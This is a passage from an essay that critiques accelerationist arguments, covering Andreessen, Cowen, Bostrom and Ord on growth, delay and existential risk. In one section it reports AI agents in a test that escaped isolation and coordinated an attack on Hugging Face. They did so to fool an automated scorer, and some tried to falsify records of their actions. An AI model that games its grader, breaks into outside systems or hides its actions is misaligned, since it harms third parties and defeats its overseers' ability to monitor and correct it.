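Andreessen is right to insist that the deaths caused by such a ban count, even though nobody can name the people who would die. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the public will send money for a sick girl they have read about, but will hardly notice a cut in hospital funding that is certain to kill somebody. Not knowing the victims is no excuse for causing their deaths. A man who poisons a bottle of milk and leaves it on a supermarket shelf is a murderer even if he never learns who bought it. Regulators also have a bad incentive, because the evening news will show them the victim of a self-driving car they approved, but not the victim of a human driver whom a safer car could have replaced.

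Calling these deaths murder is a further step. Most people think that killing is worse than failing to save. Spending your savings on a cruise, when a malaria charity could have used them to save a child, is not the same as shooting a child. Some philosophers deny that the difference matters in itself. But if they are right, Andreessen must also condemn every investor who backed a photo-sharing app when a vaccine company needed the money.

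He can reply that people who slow AI down stop others from helping, which is worse than only failing to help. If a bystander grabs the arm of a woman who is about to throw a rope to a drowning man, and the man drowns, the bystander has done something much closer to killing than a passer-by who keeps walking. A government that banned a safe, tested cancer drug out of spite would deserve the same judgement.

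The comparison works only if the rope is harmless. Suppose instead that the woman is about to race a motorboat through a crowd of swimmers to reach the drowning man. A bystander who stops her may save several lives. He is not a murderer even if he has misjudged the danger and the swimmers would have got out of the way. Which case AI resembles depends on how dangerous it is to people who never agreed to the risk, and we can't settle that by calling a slowdown "murder".

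Regulators often have to decide before anyone knows the consequences. In 1960 Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, because she thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate. Its makers promoted it as safer than barbiturates, which killed people who took too many, so an accelerationist could have accused her of causing deaths by delaying it. She kept refusing for more than a year, until doctors in Europe discovered that the drug had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies. Regulators have also delayed good drugs, and patients have died as a result. But murder normally requires an intention to kill or extreme indifference to life, and an official who is honestly trying to prevent deaths has neither.

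Andreessen also leaves it unclear who has the duty. He writes that "any deceleration" will lead to deaths, which would include deceleration by voters, campaigners and companies as well as governments. Waymo, for example, stopped its own freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. A drug company that charges more than patients can afford keeps them from a cure just as surely as a slow regulator does, yet Andreessen does not think companies must give their products away. He might say the difference is that governments use force. That is a respectable objection to regulation, but it is an objection to coercion, so the number of deaths no longer explains what is wrong with regulation.

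The same rule would condemn deaths caused by haste. In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software did not recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to turn off when the computer was driving. The backup driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

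If people who delay life-saving driverless cars are murderers, then Uber seems to be one too, since it tested them carelessly and one hit somebody. Andreessen could defend Uber by pointing to the lives that these cars will save. But that defence would let a company risk people's lives without their consent to benefit others, which fits badly with his individualism. It is more sensible to call neither the cautious regulator nor the careful tester a murderer, and to expect both to compare the lives at risk from moving too slowly with the lives at risk from moving too fast. Nick Bostrom makes this comparison for superintelligence, weighing the deaths that occur every day against the risk of extinction.

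### The goals of a toaster

Andreessen thinks the danger that AI will kill us is imaginary, so he sees little to weigh against the deaths he attributes to slowing it. In the June 2023 essay, he calls the development of AI "a moral obligation that we have to ourselves" and to our children. He says the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity is a "category error", because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", he writes, and it will no more come to life than a toaster will. He asks those who disagree to name a testable hypothesis and explain how we would know we were entering a danger zone.

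The scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, noticed that Andreessen describes AI differently when discussing its benefits. A few pages earlier, Andreessen writes that every child will have an AI tutor that is "infinitely compassionate". He could fairly reply that he means only that the tutor will behave as a compassionate person would, but a machine might also behave as a ruthless person would without having any feelings.

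Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents (models that can carry out long computer tasks by themselves) on hacking problems. Some of the problems turned out to be impossible. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 of the agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, then found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

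The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers they needed, but they believed an automated scorer would check whether they had obtained them honestly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some risked their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Others looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and sometimes succeeded on a small scale. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week later.

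The agents pursued a result for days by means nobody had approved, cooperated to get around obstacles and tried to hide what they were doing. We don't have to decide whether they wanted anything in the way people do. They didn't need to be alive to break into another company's computers, just as a chess program doesn't need to be alive to beat us.

Andreessen could point out that the agents were trying to pass a test, not to hurt anyone. OpenAI was also running them without the safeguards it uses in its public products, and it has since improved its monitoring. These are good reasons not to treat the attack as proof that AI will try to kill people. But the attack undermines his argument that AI could never do so because machines have no goals and remain under their owners' control.

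The attack is also relevant to Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and several colleagues warned that an AI trained to earn a reward might learn to get it without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Researchers have tested this prediction and confirmed it many times. They have no such test for whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, so his objection still partly applies to that claim. On the danger zone, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators, calls the incident "a major warning shot".

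Andreessen accepts that AI will help bad people do bad things. In his June essay on a16z's website, he proposes enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence. Laws against hacking may deter people who intend to hack, but nobody at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face. To prevent such accidents, companies need monitoring that detects problems within minutes, and building it may delay the release of some models. People who could have been helped by those models may die during the delay, but a later accident could kill more.

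## Tyler Cowen's Stubborn Attachments: growth compounded over generations

Andreessen worries about people who will die while a technology waits for approval. The economist Tyler Cowen looks further ahead and asks how much better off people born a century or more from now would be if growth were slightly faster. Cowen teaches at George Mason University and co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution. He isn't an e/acc writer, and his book *Stubborn Attachments* came out in 2018, four years before the movement began. But he had worked on it for about twenty years, and it makes a more developed philosophical case for treating growth as a moral priority than anyone in the movement has produced.

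*The Case for the Longer Term* (Cowen, 2019) summarises the book. Cowen thinks a society should hold stubbornly to only two things, sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights.

### Comparing whole societies

Almost every policy helps some people and hurts others. A new railway may bring cheap food to a city and ruin the farmers who used to supply it, and economists have no agreed way to weigh the gains against the losses. Cowen avoids this problem by starting with differences so large that the weighing hardly matters. Life in Denmark is much better today than it was in 1930 for virtually everyone. If so, choices that raise long-run growth are good, because they turn the poorer society into the richer one.

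Cowen is a pluralist who thinks that beauty, discovery, justice and kindness have value apart from happiness, and he argues that richer societies tend to have more of them. He concedes that someone who cares only about happiness has fairly modest reasons to want more wealth once people are comfortable. His measure of wealth, "Wealth Plus", is broader than GDP. It counts leisure, the state of the environment and other things that markets don't price, so a country that raised its GDP by polluting its rivers and working longer hours might be getting poorer by this measure.

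A review on the Cato Institute's *Stubborn Attachments* page objects that people will never agree on what belongs in Wealth Plus. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining individual rankings always gives a consistent result while meeting a few reasonable conditions. Cowen can answer that nobody needs such a method to compare today's Denmark with Denmark in the past. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), he says a society with three to five times the living standard of another is obviously better.

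But governments rarely face choices like that. Suppose a country could grow at 2% a year, or at 1.8% with an extra two weeks of holiday. After a century, the harder-working version would be only 22% richer, and many people would reasonably prefer the holidays. It would take about 560 years for one version to become three times as rich as the other. Cowen's method therefore gives clear answers only when a policy changes growth a great deal or its effects last a very long time.

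### Compounding without discounting

If income grows at a rate *g*, after *t* years it is (1 + *g*)<sup>*t*</sup> times what it was. Small differences in *g* become large ones because each year's growth builds on all the growth before it:

| Yearly growth | Income after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | × 1.6 | × 2.7 | × 7.3 |
| 2% | × 2.7 | × 7.2 | × 52 |
| 3% | × 4.4 | × 19 | × 369 |

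Cowen points out that if the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been about as poor as Mexicans were that year. South Korea was as poor as much of sub-Saharan Africa in the early 1960s.

These gains go mostly to people who aren't born yet, so how much the gains matter depends on the discount rate. Cowen accepts that a company should discount money, since $100 today can earn interest. He rejects discounting people's wellbeing merely because they live later. If we did, he says, five cents today could count for more than saving the world hundreds of years from now.

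Cowen also asks us to imagine astronauts who travel at nearly the speed of light. Under relativity, they might age only a few years while centuries passed on Earth. It would be absurd to take less care over their safety because a faster ship meant they would return further in the future. His argument requires only that a vastly better future have decisive weight in what we do now, and he doesn't insist on a discount rate of exactly zero.

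The astronaut example is a good argument against giving benefits less weight just because they come later. But we may have other reasons to give future income less weight. Future people may never exist, and if they do, they will probably be richer than we are.

### What growth does not justify

Cowen thinks some acts, such as torturing and killing babies, are wrong even if they would raise growth for ever. He says very little about which rights people have, and he told Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that rights are a "placeholder" in the book. Their purpose is to reassure readers that they needn't become evil to maximise growth.

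Cowen also brought up the Chinese government's detention of up to a million people in the country's north-west. He doubted that it would make China richer, but Wiblin asked him to suppose that it would. Cowen compared the promised benefit to a very uncertain lottery ticket, which makes it easier to refuse. Wiblin replied that respecting rights also has uncertain effects on the distant future, so uncertainty favors neither side. Wiblin is right, and Cowen then gave the better answer that if rights matter, they matter for reasons unrelated to consequences.

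Cowen's account of rights is less clear about risk. Suppose a company releases a product that has a one in a million chance of killing a bystander. If this violates her rights, nobody may drive a car, and growth will stop. If imposing a risk never violates anyone's rights, then rights don't forbid a gamble with millions of lives. The limit must be somewhere in between, but Cowen doesn't try to say where, so an accelerationist can't learn from him how much danger we may impose on other people.

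### Why the growth has to be sustainable

Cowen's rule is to maximise the rate of *sustainable* growth. If faster growth destroys civilisation, all later gains are lost. Suppose a reckless policy raises growth from 2% to 3% a year but adds a 1% yearly chance of a collapse that ends everything. Each year, expected income is multiplied by 0.99 × 1.03, or 1.0197, slightly less than the 1.02 under the cautious policy. The reckless policy also leaves only a 37% chance that anyone survives the century.

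Cowen is more cautious than this calculation implies. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the economist Eli Dourado asks him about a coin toss that would either triple the world's wealth or destroy civilisation, raising wealth by 50% on average. Cowen answers that he gives special weight to extinction and would refuse a double-or-nothing bet even with a 51% chance of winning. He admits that he has no general formula for trading growth against safety.

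Cowen thinks growth and survival usually go together. A country that stays poor may be conquered by a hostile neighbour, while a rich one can afford to protect itself against asteroids. He cites the Soviet Union, whose rapid growth under Stalin helped it defeat the Nazis. Wiblin pointed out that the same growth led to a nuclear standoff, and that nobody in 1949 knew it would end without a war. Cowen's favourable verdict therefore relies partly on hindsight.

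Cowen also doesn't believe that we could stop growth. He imagines learning that civilisation will probably destroy itself unless we all live like hobbits, and says that only brutal totalitarians could create such a society. This is a persuasive argument against halting growth in general, but a government that delays one dangerous technology isn't trying to remake society in this way.

### What Cowen asks of people

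Cowen told Wiblin that people are obliged to act in ways that maximise growth, though for most this means earning a living, saving and raising their children well. In his replies on Cato Unbound, he adds that most people should give away at least a tenth of their income and stop taking intoxicating substances. He contrasts this with the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries should give far more to the poor, and remarks that no society has ever lived by Singer's principles.

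Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, finds it odd that such a radical premise would change so little about how we live. She says that because nobody knows how to help people who will live in a thousand years, Cowen can only advise us to carry on roughly as before. Cowen answers that the world is nowhere near maximising sustainable growth. For example, he would spend much less on the elderly and much more on the young.

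He supports this proposal partly by suggesting that a new life makes up for some of the value lost when another ends. Callard replies that people, unlike houses, can't replace one another, and that we should ask how much medical care we owe each person instead of what a life is worth. She also argues, on Cowen's own terms, that people who know somebody will look after them in old age may take more risks when they are young, which could raise growth. Cowen would need evidence about this but gives none.

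Dourado offers more practical suggestions. He would let people build more homes in productive cities, admit many more immigrants, pay for more basic research and accept lower safety standards for new technologies. These are typical concerns of progress studies, a field that Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, proposed in The Atlantic in 2019. Its supporters ask why some places and periods make much more progress than others. Many of them fear that progress in rich countries has slowed since the early 1970s, and they look for remedies in how governments fund science and regulate building. They share e/acc's enthusiasm for growth, but they argue for it one reform at a time, so evidence against one reform need not discredit the others.

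Cowen told Patel in 2024 that he expected AI to add only about half a percentage point a year to growth. He said hospitals, schools and government offices would adopt it slowly, and once intelligence was plentiful, energy shortages and slow regulators would hold the economy back. He still called the effect enormous over 30 or 40 years. An extra half point a year would make people about 22% richer after 40 years than they would otherwise have been. Patel wondered how reforming a research agency could speed up growth if billions of machine workers could not. Cowen answered that adding more of one thing brings smaller and smaller gains, which is a reason to work on whatever is scarcest.

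### Grandchildren who are already rich

Joshua Kim of Dartmouth College accepts what Cowen says about compounding but draws a different conclusion. Even with modest growth, he expects American output per head to rise from about $60,000 in 2019 to about $90,000 in 2050. If our grandchildren will be so much richer than we are, he asks, why shouldn't we share more of what we have now instead of making them richer still?

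This objection is stronger than it looks, because wellbeing may not compound as income does. Many surveys suggest that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, which goes up by the same amount each year when income grows at a steady rate. If so, an extra percentage point of growth adds a fixed amount of wellbeing every year, and the gains accumulate linearly rather than exponentially.

If one policy made everyone 10% richer at once and another raised growth by a tenth of a percentage point, people under the second would take about a century to become as rich as people under the first, and about two centuries to make up for the wellbeing they had missed. The comparison still supports Cowen's argument for growth, but only if the faster growth lasts that long.

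His own expectations make the problem worse. When Wiblin asked whether future technology could make life a hundred or a thousand times better, Cowen said he thought it could become "twice as good and quite a bit longer". But 2% growth for 700 years would multiply income by about a million. If all that money can only make life twice as good, most of it will do very little, and faster growth will mainly let people reach the best possible life sooner. (Toby Ord has developed a related objection about what we gain by reaching a finite future earlier.)

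Cowen could reply that a pluralist also values art and discovery, and that a richer world could support more people. Both points have some force, but other values may have diminishing returns too. A world with a thousand orchestras doesn't obviously have a thousand times the musical value of a world with one.

### Helping the poor now or later

Cowen opposes redistribution when it reduces growth, but he supports some of it, such as programmes against malnutrition, because healthy children become more productive adults. He makes a similar point about education, which Kim wants the government to fund more generously. He told Wiblin that he would urge people to give most of their income to the very poor if that did the most for growth, though he thinks rich people can sometimes invest the money and give away more later.

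Suppose a donor has $100 that she could give to a villager who lives on $1,000 a year. If she gives it now, his income for that year rises by 10%. If she invests it at 5% for fifty years, it becomes about $1,150. If incomes in the village grow by 2% a year in the meantime, his grandson will live on about $2,700 and the gift will raise his income by 43%, so waiting is much better. But if village incomes grow by 6% a year, the grandson will earn about $18,400 and the gift will add only 6%, so it is better to give the money now.

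Waiting also helps only if somebody eventually gives the money away. If the donor leaves it to her grandson, who might be earning $135,000 by then, it adds less than 1% to his income. Cowen argues that growth in rich countries benefits poor ones anyway, because poor countries can export to them and copy their medicines and machines. This has happened, most of all in China, but it is a slow and uncertain way to help a particular village.

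Poor people can invest too. When the economists Suresh de Mel, David McKenzie and Christopher Woodruff gave small grants to tiny businesses in Sri Lanka, they estimated that the money earned about 5% a month, a return few investors in New York match. Where returns are that high, giving money to poor people satisfies both Cowen's rule and Singer's.

### Whether faster growth lasts

The table of growth rates assumes that a higher rate lasts for a century. A reform might instead raise growth from 2% to 3% for ten years, after which growth returns to 2%. Income would then stay about 10% higher than without the reform, for as long as the 2% trend continues. If the extra percentage point lasted a hundred years, income would be 165% higher by the end.

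Most reforms seem to raise the growth rate only temporarily. South Korea grew quickly because it could adopt technologies that richer countries had already invented, and it slowed as it caught up. American income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year since the 1870s, even though schooling and spending on research have increased enormously. If those changes didn't permanently raise the rate, a tax reform probably won't either.

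Cowen argues that gains persist by pointing out that regions that did well centuries ago are often still ahead today. But this is evidence that a richer region can keep its lead, not that it keeps growing faster. The temporary boost would still be valuable, since 10% of the world's output is more than $10 trillion a year. But it doesn't have the overwhelming importance that Cowen gives to growth, and other good causes can compete with it.

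Cowen considers the weakest point of his book to be the possibility that progress is temporary, as many ancient Greeks believed, and that civilisation may slide back to where it was. He replies that even if decline had a 37% chance, the 63% chance of progress would dominate the calculation. He admits that if the chance of progress were only 1%, his argument would be a version of Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward is supposed to outweigh every other consideration.

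### How long civilisation will last

Cowen's argument assumes that civilisation will last a long time, but not millions of years. If it is about to end, growth has no time to compound. If it could last for millions of years, keeping it alive matters so much more than making it richer that we should care almost entirely about safety. Cowen explained this in *Tyler Cowen* when Patel asked him about an earlier lecture, where he recalled guessing, half in jest, that we have another 700 or 800 years. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Tyler Cowen* episode, he called even that figure generous.

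His reason is that a major war, though unlikely in any given year, will happen over enough years, and he wonders what the world will be like when a nuclear weapon costs $50,000. He thinks civilisation as we know it may not survive, though he doesn't expect everyone to die. He also doubts that people will ever settle other solar systems, which could protect them against a disaster on Earth.

The guess matters a great deal because the value of preventing a catastrophe depends on how long civilisation would otherwise last. Suppose a policy lowers the chance that civilisation ends this year by a tenth of a percentage point. If civilisation would otherwise last 750 years, the policy saves nine months on average. If it would last a million years, the policy saves a thousand years. Someone who accepts everything else in the book but is more hopeful than Cowen about avoiding war should therefore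 care less about growth and more about safety. It is strange for the duty to speed up growth to depend on pessimism, and Cowen's half-joking estimate is a weak reason to accept that duty.

### Growth on a finite planet

Growth itself is also hard to sustain over the long run. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, calculates that if the world economy kept growing by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would become about 3 × 10<sup>70</sup> times as large. Our galaxy probably contains fewer atoms than that, so Karnofsky concludes that each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

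Some readers answered that value could keep rising without more materials, since a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky rejects this in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, arguing that it works for a while, but songs would have to become better by an almost unimaginable factor. Other readers asked why anyone should care about a limit thousands of years away. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he explains that he tries to see history as an observer billions of years old would, to whom the present rate of growth has only just begun.

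Cowen expects civilisation to end long before then, so the atoms are not a serious difficulty for him. Energy is a nearer difficulty. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it comes from coal, nuclear fusion or solar panels in space. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, identifies this waste heat as a limit even for a superintelligence. If energy use grew by 2% a year, in about two centuries the heat would warm the Earth roughly as strongly as all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air so far. In about 460 years, it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the planet.

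Cowen told Patel that he doesn't think energy or living space will limit growth, and joked that he will go to Mars once people have filled up Nevada. He may be right about space, but for growth to continue at 2% for even his 700 years, income would have to become almost entirely independent of energy use.

### The post-growth critique

Post-growth economists think that rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth well before they reach such limits. Some of them advocate degrowth, a planned reduction in what rich countries produce and consume, together with more sharing. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives three of their reasons: economic activity is closely tied to the use of energy and materials, extra income does little for people whose needs are already met, and growth in rich countries has been falling anyway.

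The first reason matters most for Cowen, since he accepts that growth must not destroy the environment it depends on. Economists still dispute the second. The third is weak, because a decline may be a reason to try harder, and Cowen treats it as one.

The evidence on whether economies can grow while using fewer resources and emitting less is mixed. Britain roughly halved its greenhouse gas emissions between 1990 and 2023 while its economy grew by about 80%. Part of the fall came from importing goods that Britons used to make, but emissions have dropped since the mid-2000s even counting those imports. Global material extraction, however, rose from about 30 billion tonnes in 1970 to more than 100 billion in 2024. Output grew faster, so each dollar of it now requires less material. When Helmut Haberl and his colleagues reviewed 835 studies in 2020, they found many cases in which resource use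 grew more slowly than the economy, but few in which it fell for a long time while the economy grew.

O'Neill and colleagues expect AI to make matters worse because of the rebound effect. If a factory becomes more efficient, its products get cheaper and people buy more of them. Suppose a new engine halves the fuel a lorry needs per mile. If haulage firms then drive 50% more miles, they still save a quarter of the fuel, but if they drive three times as far, they burn 50% more. Recent studies suggest that rebound may cancel more than half of the energy savings across whole economies. That still leaves some saving, but explosive growth could easily outweigh it.

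This critique counts strongly against e/acc writers who want energy use to rise as fast as possible. It is weaker against Cowen, who wants governments to protect the environment and would subtract ecological harm from Wealth Plus. O'Neill and colleagues propose caps on resource use, and Cowen could accept a cap wherever the harm was large enough. The economy could keep growing if companies found ways to grow within the cap. If they couldn't, the earlier growth was never sustainable in his sense.

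Pueyo raises a different worry, that growth using no extra resources might bring people no benefit. GDP could keep rising through online services, for example, because companies had used AI to make people addicted to buying things. Cowen's measure would in principle exclude such purchases, but somebody would have to decide which ones to exclude.

Wealth Plus also leaves out animals. Cowen concedes that growth may be bad for them, since richer people have usually eaten more meat, much of it from factory farms. The Foresight Institute's *Stubborn Attachments* page lists this among the known problems with his argument. Cowen replies that other philosophers haven't worked out how to weigh animals against humans either. That is a fair defence of him, but it doesn't address the possible harm to animals.

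## Bostrom, Ord and Clancy: what bringing progress forward is worth

Cowen's case for growth weakens if civilisation could last for millions of years, because keeping it alive would then matter far more than making it richer. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, reached the same conclusion from a premise accelerationists would like. Stars are pouring their energy into empty space, and every year that no advanced civilisation uses it to support happy lives is a loss.

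### Ten million years of delay

Bostrom estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. He assumed that a computer powered by one star could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10<sup>17</sup>. All the stars together could then run 10<sup>38</sup> minds at once. If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay loses 10<sup>38</sup> potential lives, or roughly 10<sup>29</sup> a second. His lower estimate, which doesn't depend on software being conscious, assumes ten billion biological humans per star and gives a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

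If this were the whole story, settling space one second earlier would do more good than almost any charity. But humanity might die out before it settles anything. Suppose a settled future would last *L* years and produce value *v* each year, and that we have a probability *p* of reaching it. Its expected value is *p* × *v* × *L*. The stars will burn out at the same time whatever we do, so a delay of *d* years costs *p* × *v* × *d*. Raising the probability of success by Δ*p* gains Δ*p* × *v* × *L*. The gain and the loss are roughly equal when:

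*d* = *L* × Δ*p* / *p*

Galaxies last for billions of years. If *L* is one billion years, *p* is close to 1 and Δ*p* is one percentage point, the break-even delay is 10 million years. Bostrom says "over 10 million years", and the figure rises if the future is longer or our chances are worse. He concludes that people who want to maximise total wellbeing should make reducing existential risk their first, second, third and fourth priorities.

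By the same formula, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it raised our chance of survival by more than one in a hundred million. But a delay could also lower our chances by that much, for example by leaving us exposed to nuclear war for longer, and then it would be a mistake. Nobody can estimate effects this small, so Bostrom's argument is useful only when we have good reason to think that a policy makes us safer or less safe.

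The result also depends heavily on *L*. If Cowen's guess of around 750 years is right, a percentage point of safety is worth only seven and a half years of delay. If civilisation faces a 1% chance of ending in every century, it will last about ten thousand years on average, and a percentage point is worth about a century of delay. Bostrom's argument requires humanity to become extremely safe once it has survived the near future. That is possible, because a war or plague could hardly reach every settled star, but he doesn't argue for it in the essay.

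### If only people alive now count

Bostrom gives different advice to people with a person-affecting view. If nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of the roughly six billion lives in the world when he wrote. He considers this a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

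However, he thinks it unwise to be more than 99% sure that nobody alive will benefit. New technology might halt ageing, and people who lived to see it might enjoy billions of years of experience. A woman of sixty needs that technology to arrive before she dies, and a delay that makes humanity safer may come too late for her. Someone who cares only about existing people therefore has to weigh deaths from old age against the danger of extinction, and has much more reason to want speed. (Bostrom returned to this balance in a 2026 paper about superintelligence.)

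The person-affecting view suits Andreessen, who stresses the people who will die waiting. But almost any large change in policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, and so changes who is born. On a person-affecting view, making the world richer does not benefit the people who are born as a result. An accelerationist who adopts this view to avoid Bostrom's argument about a ten-million-year delay must therefore give up Cowen's appeal to the wealth of later generations.

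### Fixed and moving ends

Bostrom treats reaching the future sooner as a benefit, though a small one compared with safety. Toby Ord, the philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, questions whether it is a benefit at all in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by the research institute Forethought. He imagines a burst of progress that puts everything, including technology, laws and moral attitudes, a year ahead of where it would have been.

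Suppose that life is worth 1 this year, 2 next year, then 3 and 4, after which humanity ends. If we jump ahead by a year, the result depends on whether the end also comes sooner:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| A year ahead, end date fixed | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| A year ahead, end a year sooner | 2 | 3 | 4 | none | 9 |

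If an asteroid will destroy us on a fixed date, bringing progress forward by a year means we exchange a year worth 1 for a year worth 5. If we will destroy ourselves with some invention, and it also arrives a year early, we lose the year worth 1 and gain nothing. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, since you reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer song.

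Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, gives the general formulas. If a year is worth *v*<sub>0</sub> now and *v*<sub>τ</sub> at the end, advancing progress by a short time δ*t* changes the value of the future by about:

- (*v*<sub>τ</sub> − *v*<sub>0</sub>) × δ*t* if the end is fixed
- −*v*<sub>0</sub> × δ*t* if the end moves with progress

The timing of the sun's death or a supervolcanic eruption doesn't depend on how fast we progress, but faster progress could bring forward an end caused by nuclear war, resource depletion or gradual bureaucratic stagnation. Ord doesn't say which kind of end is more likely, and he insists that he is not arguing against progress. He argues that historians can show in great detail that progress has improved people's lives without showing whether it has also brought our extinction closer. If he is right, even perfect evidence that growth has been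 good would not settle whether faster growth would be better.

He thinks economists overlooked the problem because their models usually assume that progress continues forever. In those models, each year can borrow the benefits of the next, as in a Ponzi scheme that never runs out of new investors.

Speeding up progress can be worthwhile even if we aren't sure that the end is fixed. If *q* is the probability that it is, the two formulas together imply that an advance is good on average whenever *q* × *v*<sub>τ</sub> is greater than *v*<sub>0</sub>. In the example, the extra year is five times as good as the present one, so *q* has to be above 20%. If the extra year were ten times as good, *q* would only have to be above 10%. Ord considers this a promising way to rescue the case for progress.

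*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* goes further and recommends acting as if the date of humanity's end is fixed. A civilisation that survives until nature stops it has probably spread through space and learned to govern itself well, so most of the value we could create lies in such futures. The essay also concedes that self-inflicted ends may be much more likely, and that rushing could make them more likely still. Another difficulty is that the gain in Ord's formula depends on how good the final year is, not on how good the whole future is. The formula would give only a small gain if people living around the last dying star had a poor final year, even after a billion excellent ones.

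Even if the date of humanity's end is fixed, advancing progress is worth more in a long future than in a short one only if the long future's final year is better. Ord calculates that if humanity would last a million years, advancing progress by a year would be roughly as valuable as raising our chance of survival by one in a million. He thinks raising our chance of survival by that much would be much easier, since moving everything ahead by a year might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year.

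An accelerationist might hope to make progress permanently faster instead of speeding it up once. If progress ran 1% faster for ever, people would do in 10,000 years what would otherwise take 10,100. If the date of humanity's end is fixed, they could spend the extra century at the highest level they had reached. If faster progress also brings the end forward, they would pass through the same stages and die out a century earlier. Most inventions don't have such a lasting effect, because somebody else would have made them later. Farming, for example, began independently in at least five parts of the world.

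### Replies to Ord

One reply is to discount the future. At a discount rate of 20% a year, the original four years are worth 7.06 and the hurried three are worth 7.28, so hurrying is better even though the end comes sooner. Over a longer future, a much lower rate could have the same effect. In the Forethought paper, Ord answers that this makes the case for progress depend on impatience. It amounts to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today", and the people robbed would be those alive near the end. He also cites research by Shane Frederick, who found that people are roughly indifferent to the timing of benefits that go to others.

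Another reply is that progress protects us from nature. If we learn to deflect asteroids a year sooner, we are safe from them for an extra year. Ord answers that natural risks are very small, and he puts them below one in a thousand per century. Our species has survived for about 300,000 years. If nature had a 1% chance of wiping us out in each century, the odds against surviving that long would be about twelve trillion to one.

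This reply is better than he allows. If the risk is one in a thousand per century, a year of complete protection would remove a risk of one in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, that is worth ten years on average, which is more than the one year lost if humanity's end also comes a year sooner. But the benefit would disappear if faster progress also added a one in 100,000 chance of a human-made catastrophe. The reply therefore works only if progress does not add such risks, or if it lowers them too, as it does in some of Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner's models.

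Someone who thinks the world is full of misery now may want to skip a year whatever happens at the end. Factory farms kill tens of billions of animals a year, and if their suffering outweighs everything good in human life, the present year has a negative value. If the four years are worth −1, 2, 3 and 4, their total is 8, and skipping the first raises it to 9. The reasoning is sound, but few advocates of progress would want to defend progress by saying that the world is currently worse than nothing. The argument also assumes that progress will end factory farming, although so far progress has made it possible.

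Ord accepts that progress may be much better than stagnation. Four years worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 are better than four years worth 1 each, even if humanity then destroys itself in both cases. Some people add that a society can't stagnate for long, because institutions decay and quarrels over a fixed amount of wealth turn violent. If so, we have a strong reason to keep growing, but that doesn't give us a reason to grow as fast as possible.

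### Advancing progress and changing its direction

Nobody can push everything forward by a year. If a town gets cars a year early but gets traffic lights on the original date, it has a year of cars without traffic lights that would never have happened otherwise. Similarly, a company that speeds up AI changes the order in which things arrive, because it does not speed up courts, schools or international treaties to match.

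Ord calls a deliberate change of this kind differential progress. He includes both differential technological development, which speeds up protective technologies and slows down dangerous ones, and faster moral and institutional progress. Such changes can matter much more than an advance because they may affect how long humanity lasts. But if advancing everything would be harmful and advancing some things would be good, advancing the rest must be especially harmful, and it may be best to delay it.

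This makes sense only if people can tell useful technologies from harmful ones. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that they can't, because useful and harmful techniques lie so close together. He expected any attempt to separate them to fail within about a decade. He may be right, but even a few years of separation could be valuable if people used the time to prepare a defence.

### Clancy's year without science

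The economist Matt Clancy wrote *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. The report estimates both the benefits of scientific progress and the harm from one danger it could bring. Clancy worries that advances in biology will let small groups design viruses deadlier than any found in nature. He calls the period in which they can do so the "time of perils" and assumes it will begin around 2038. He leaves out the dangers of AI itself because companies drive its progress, whereas most basic biology takes place in universities.

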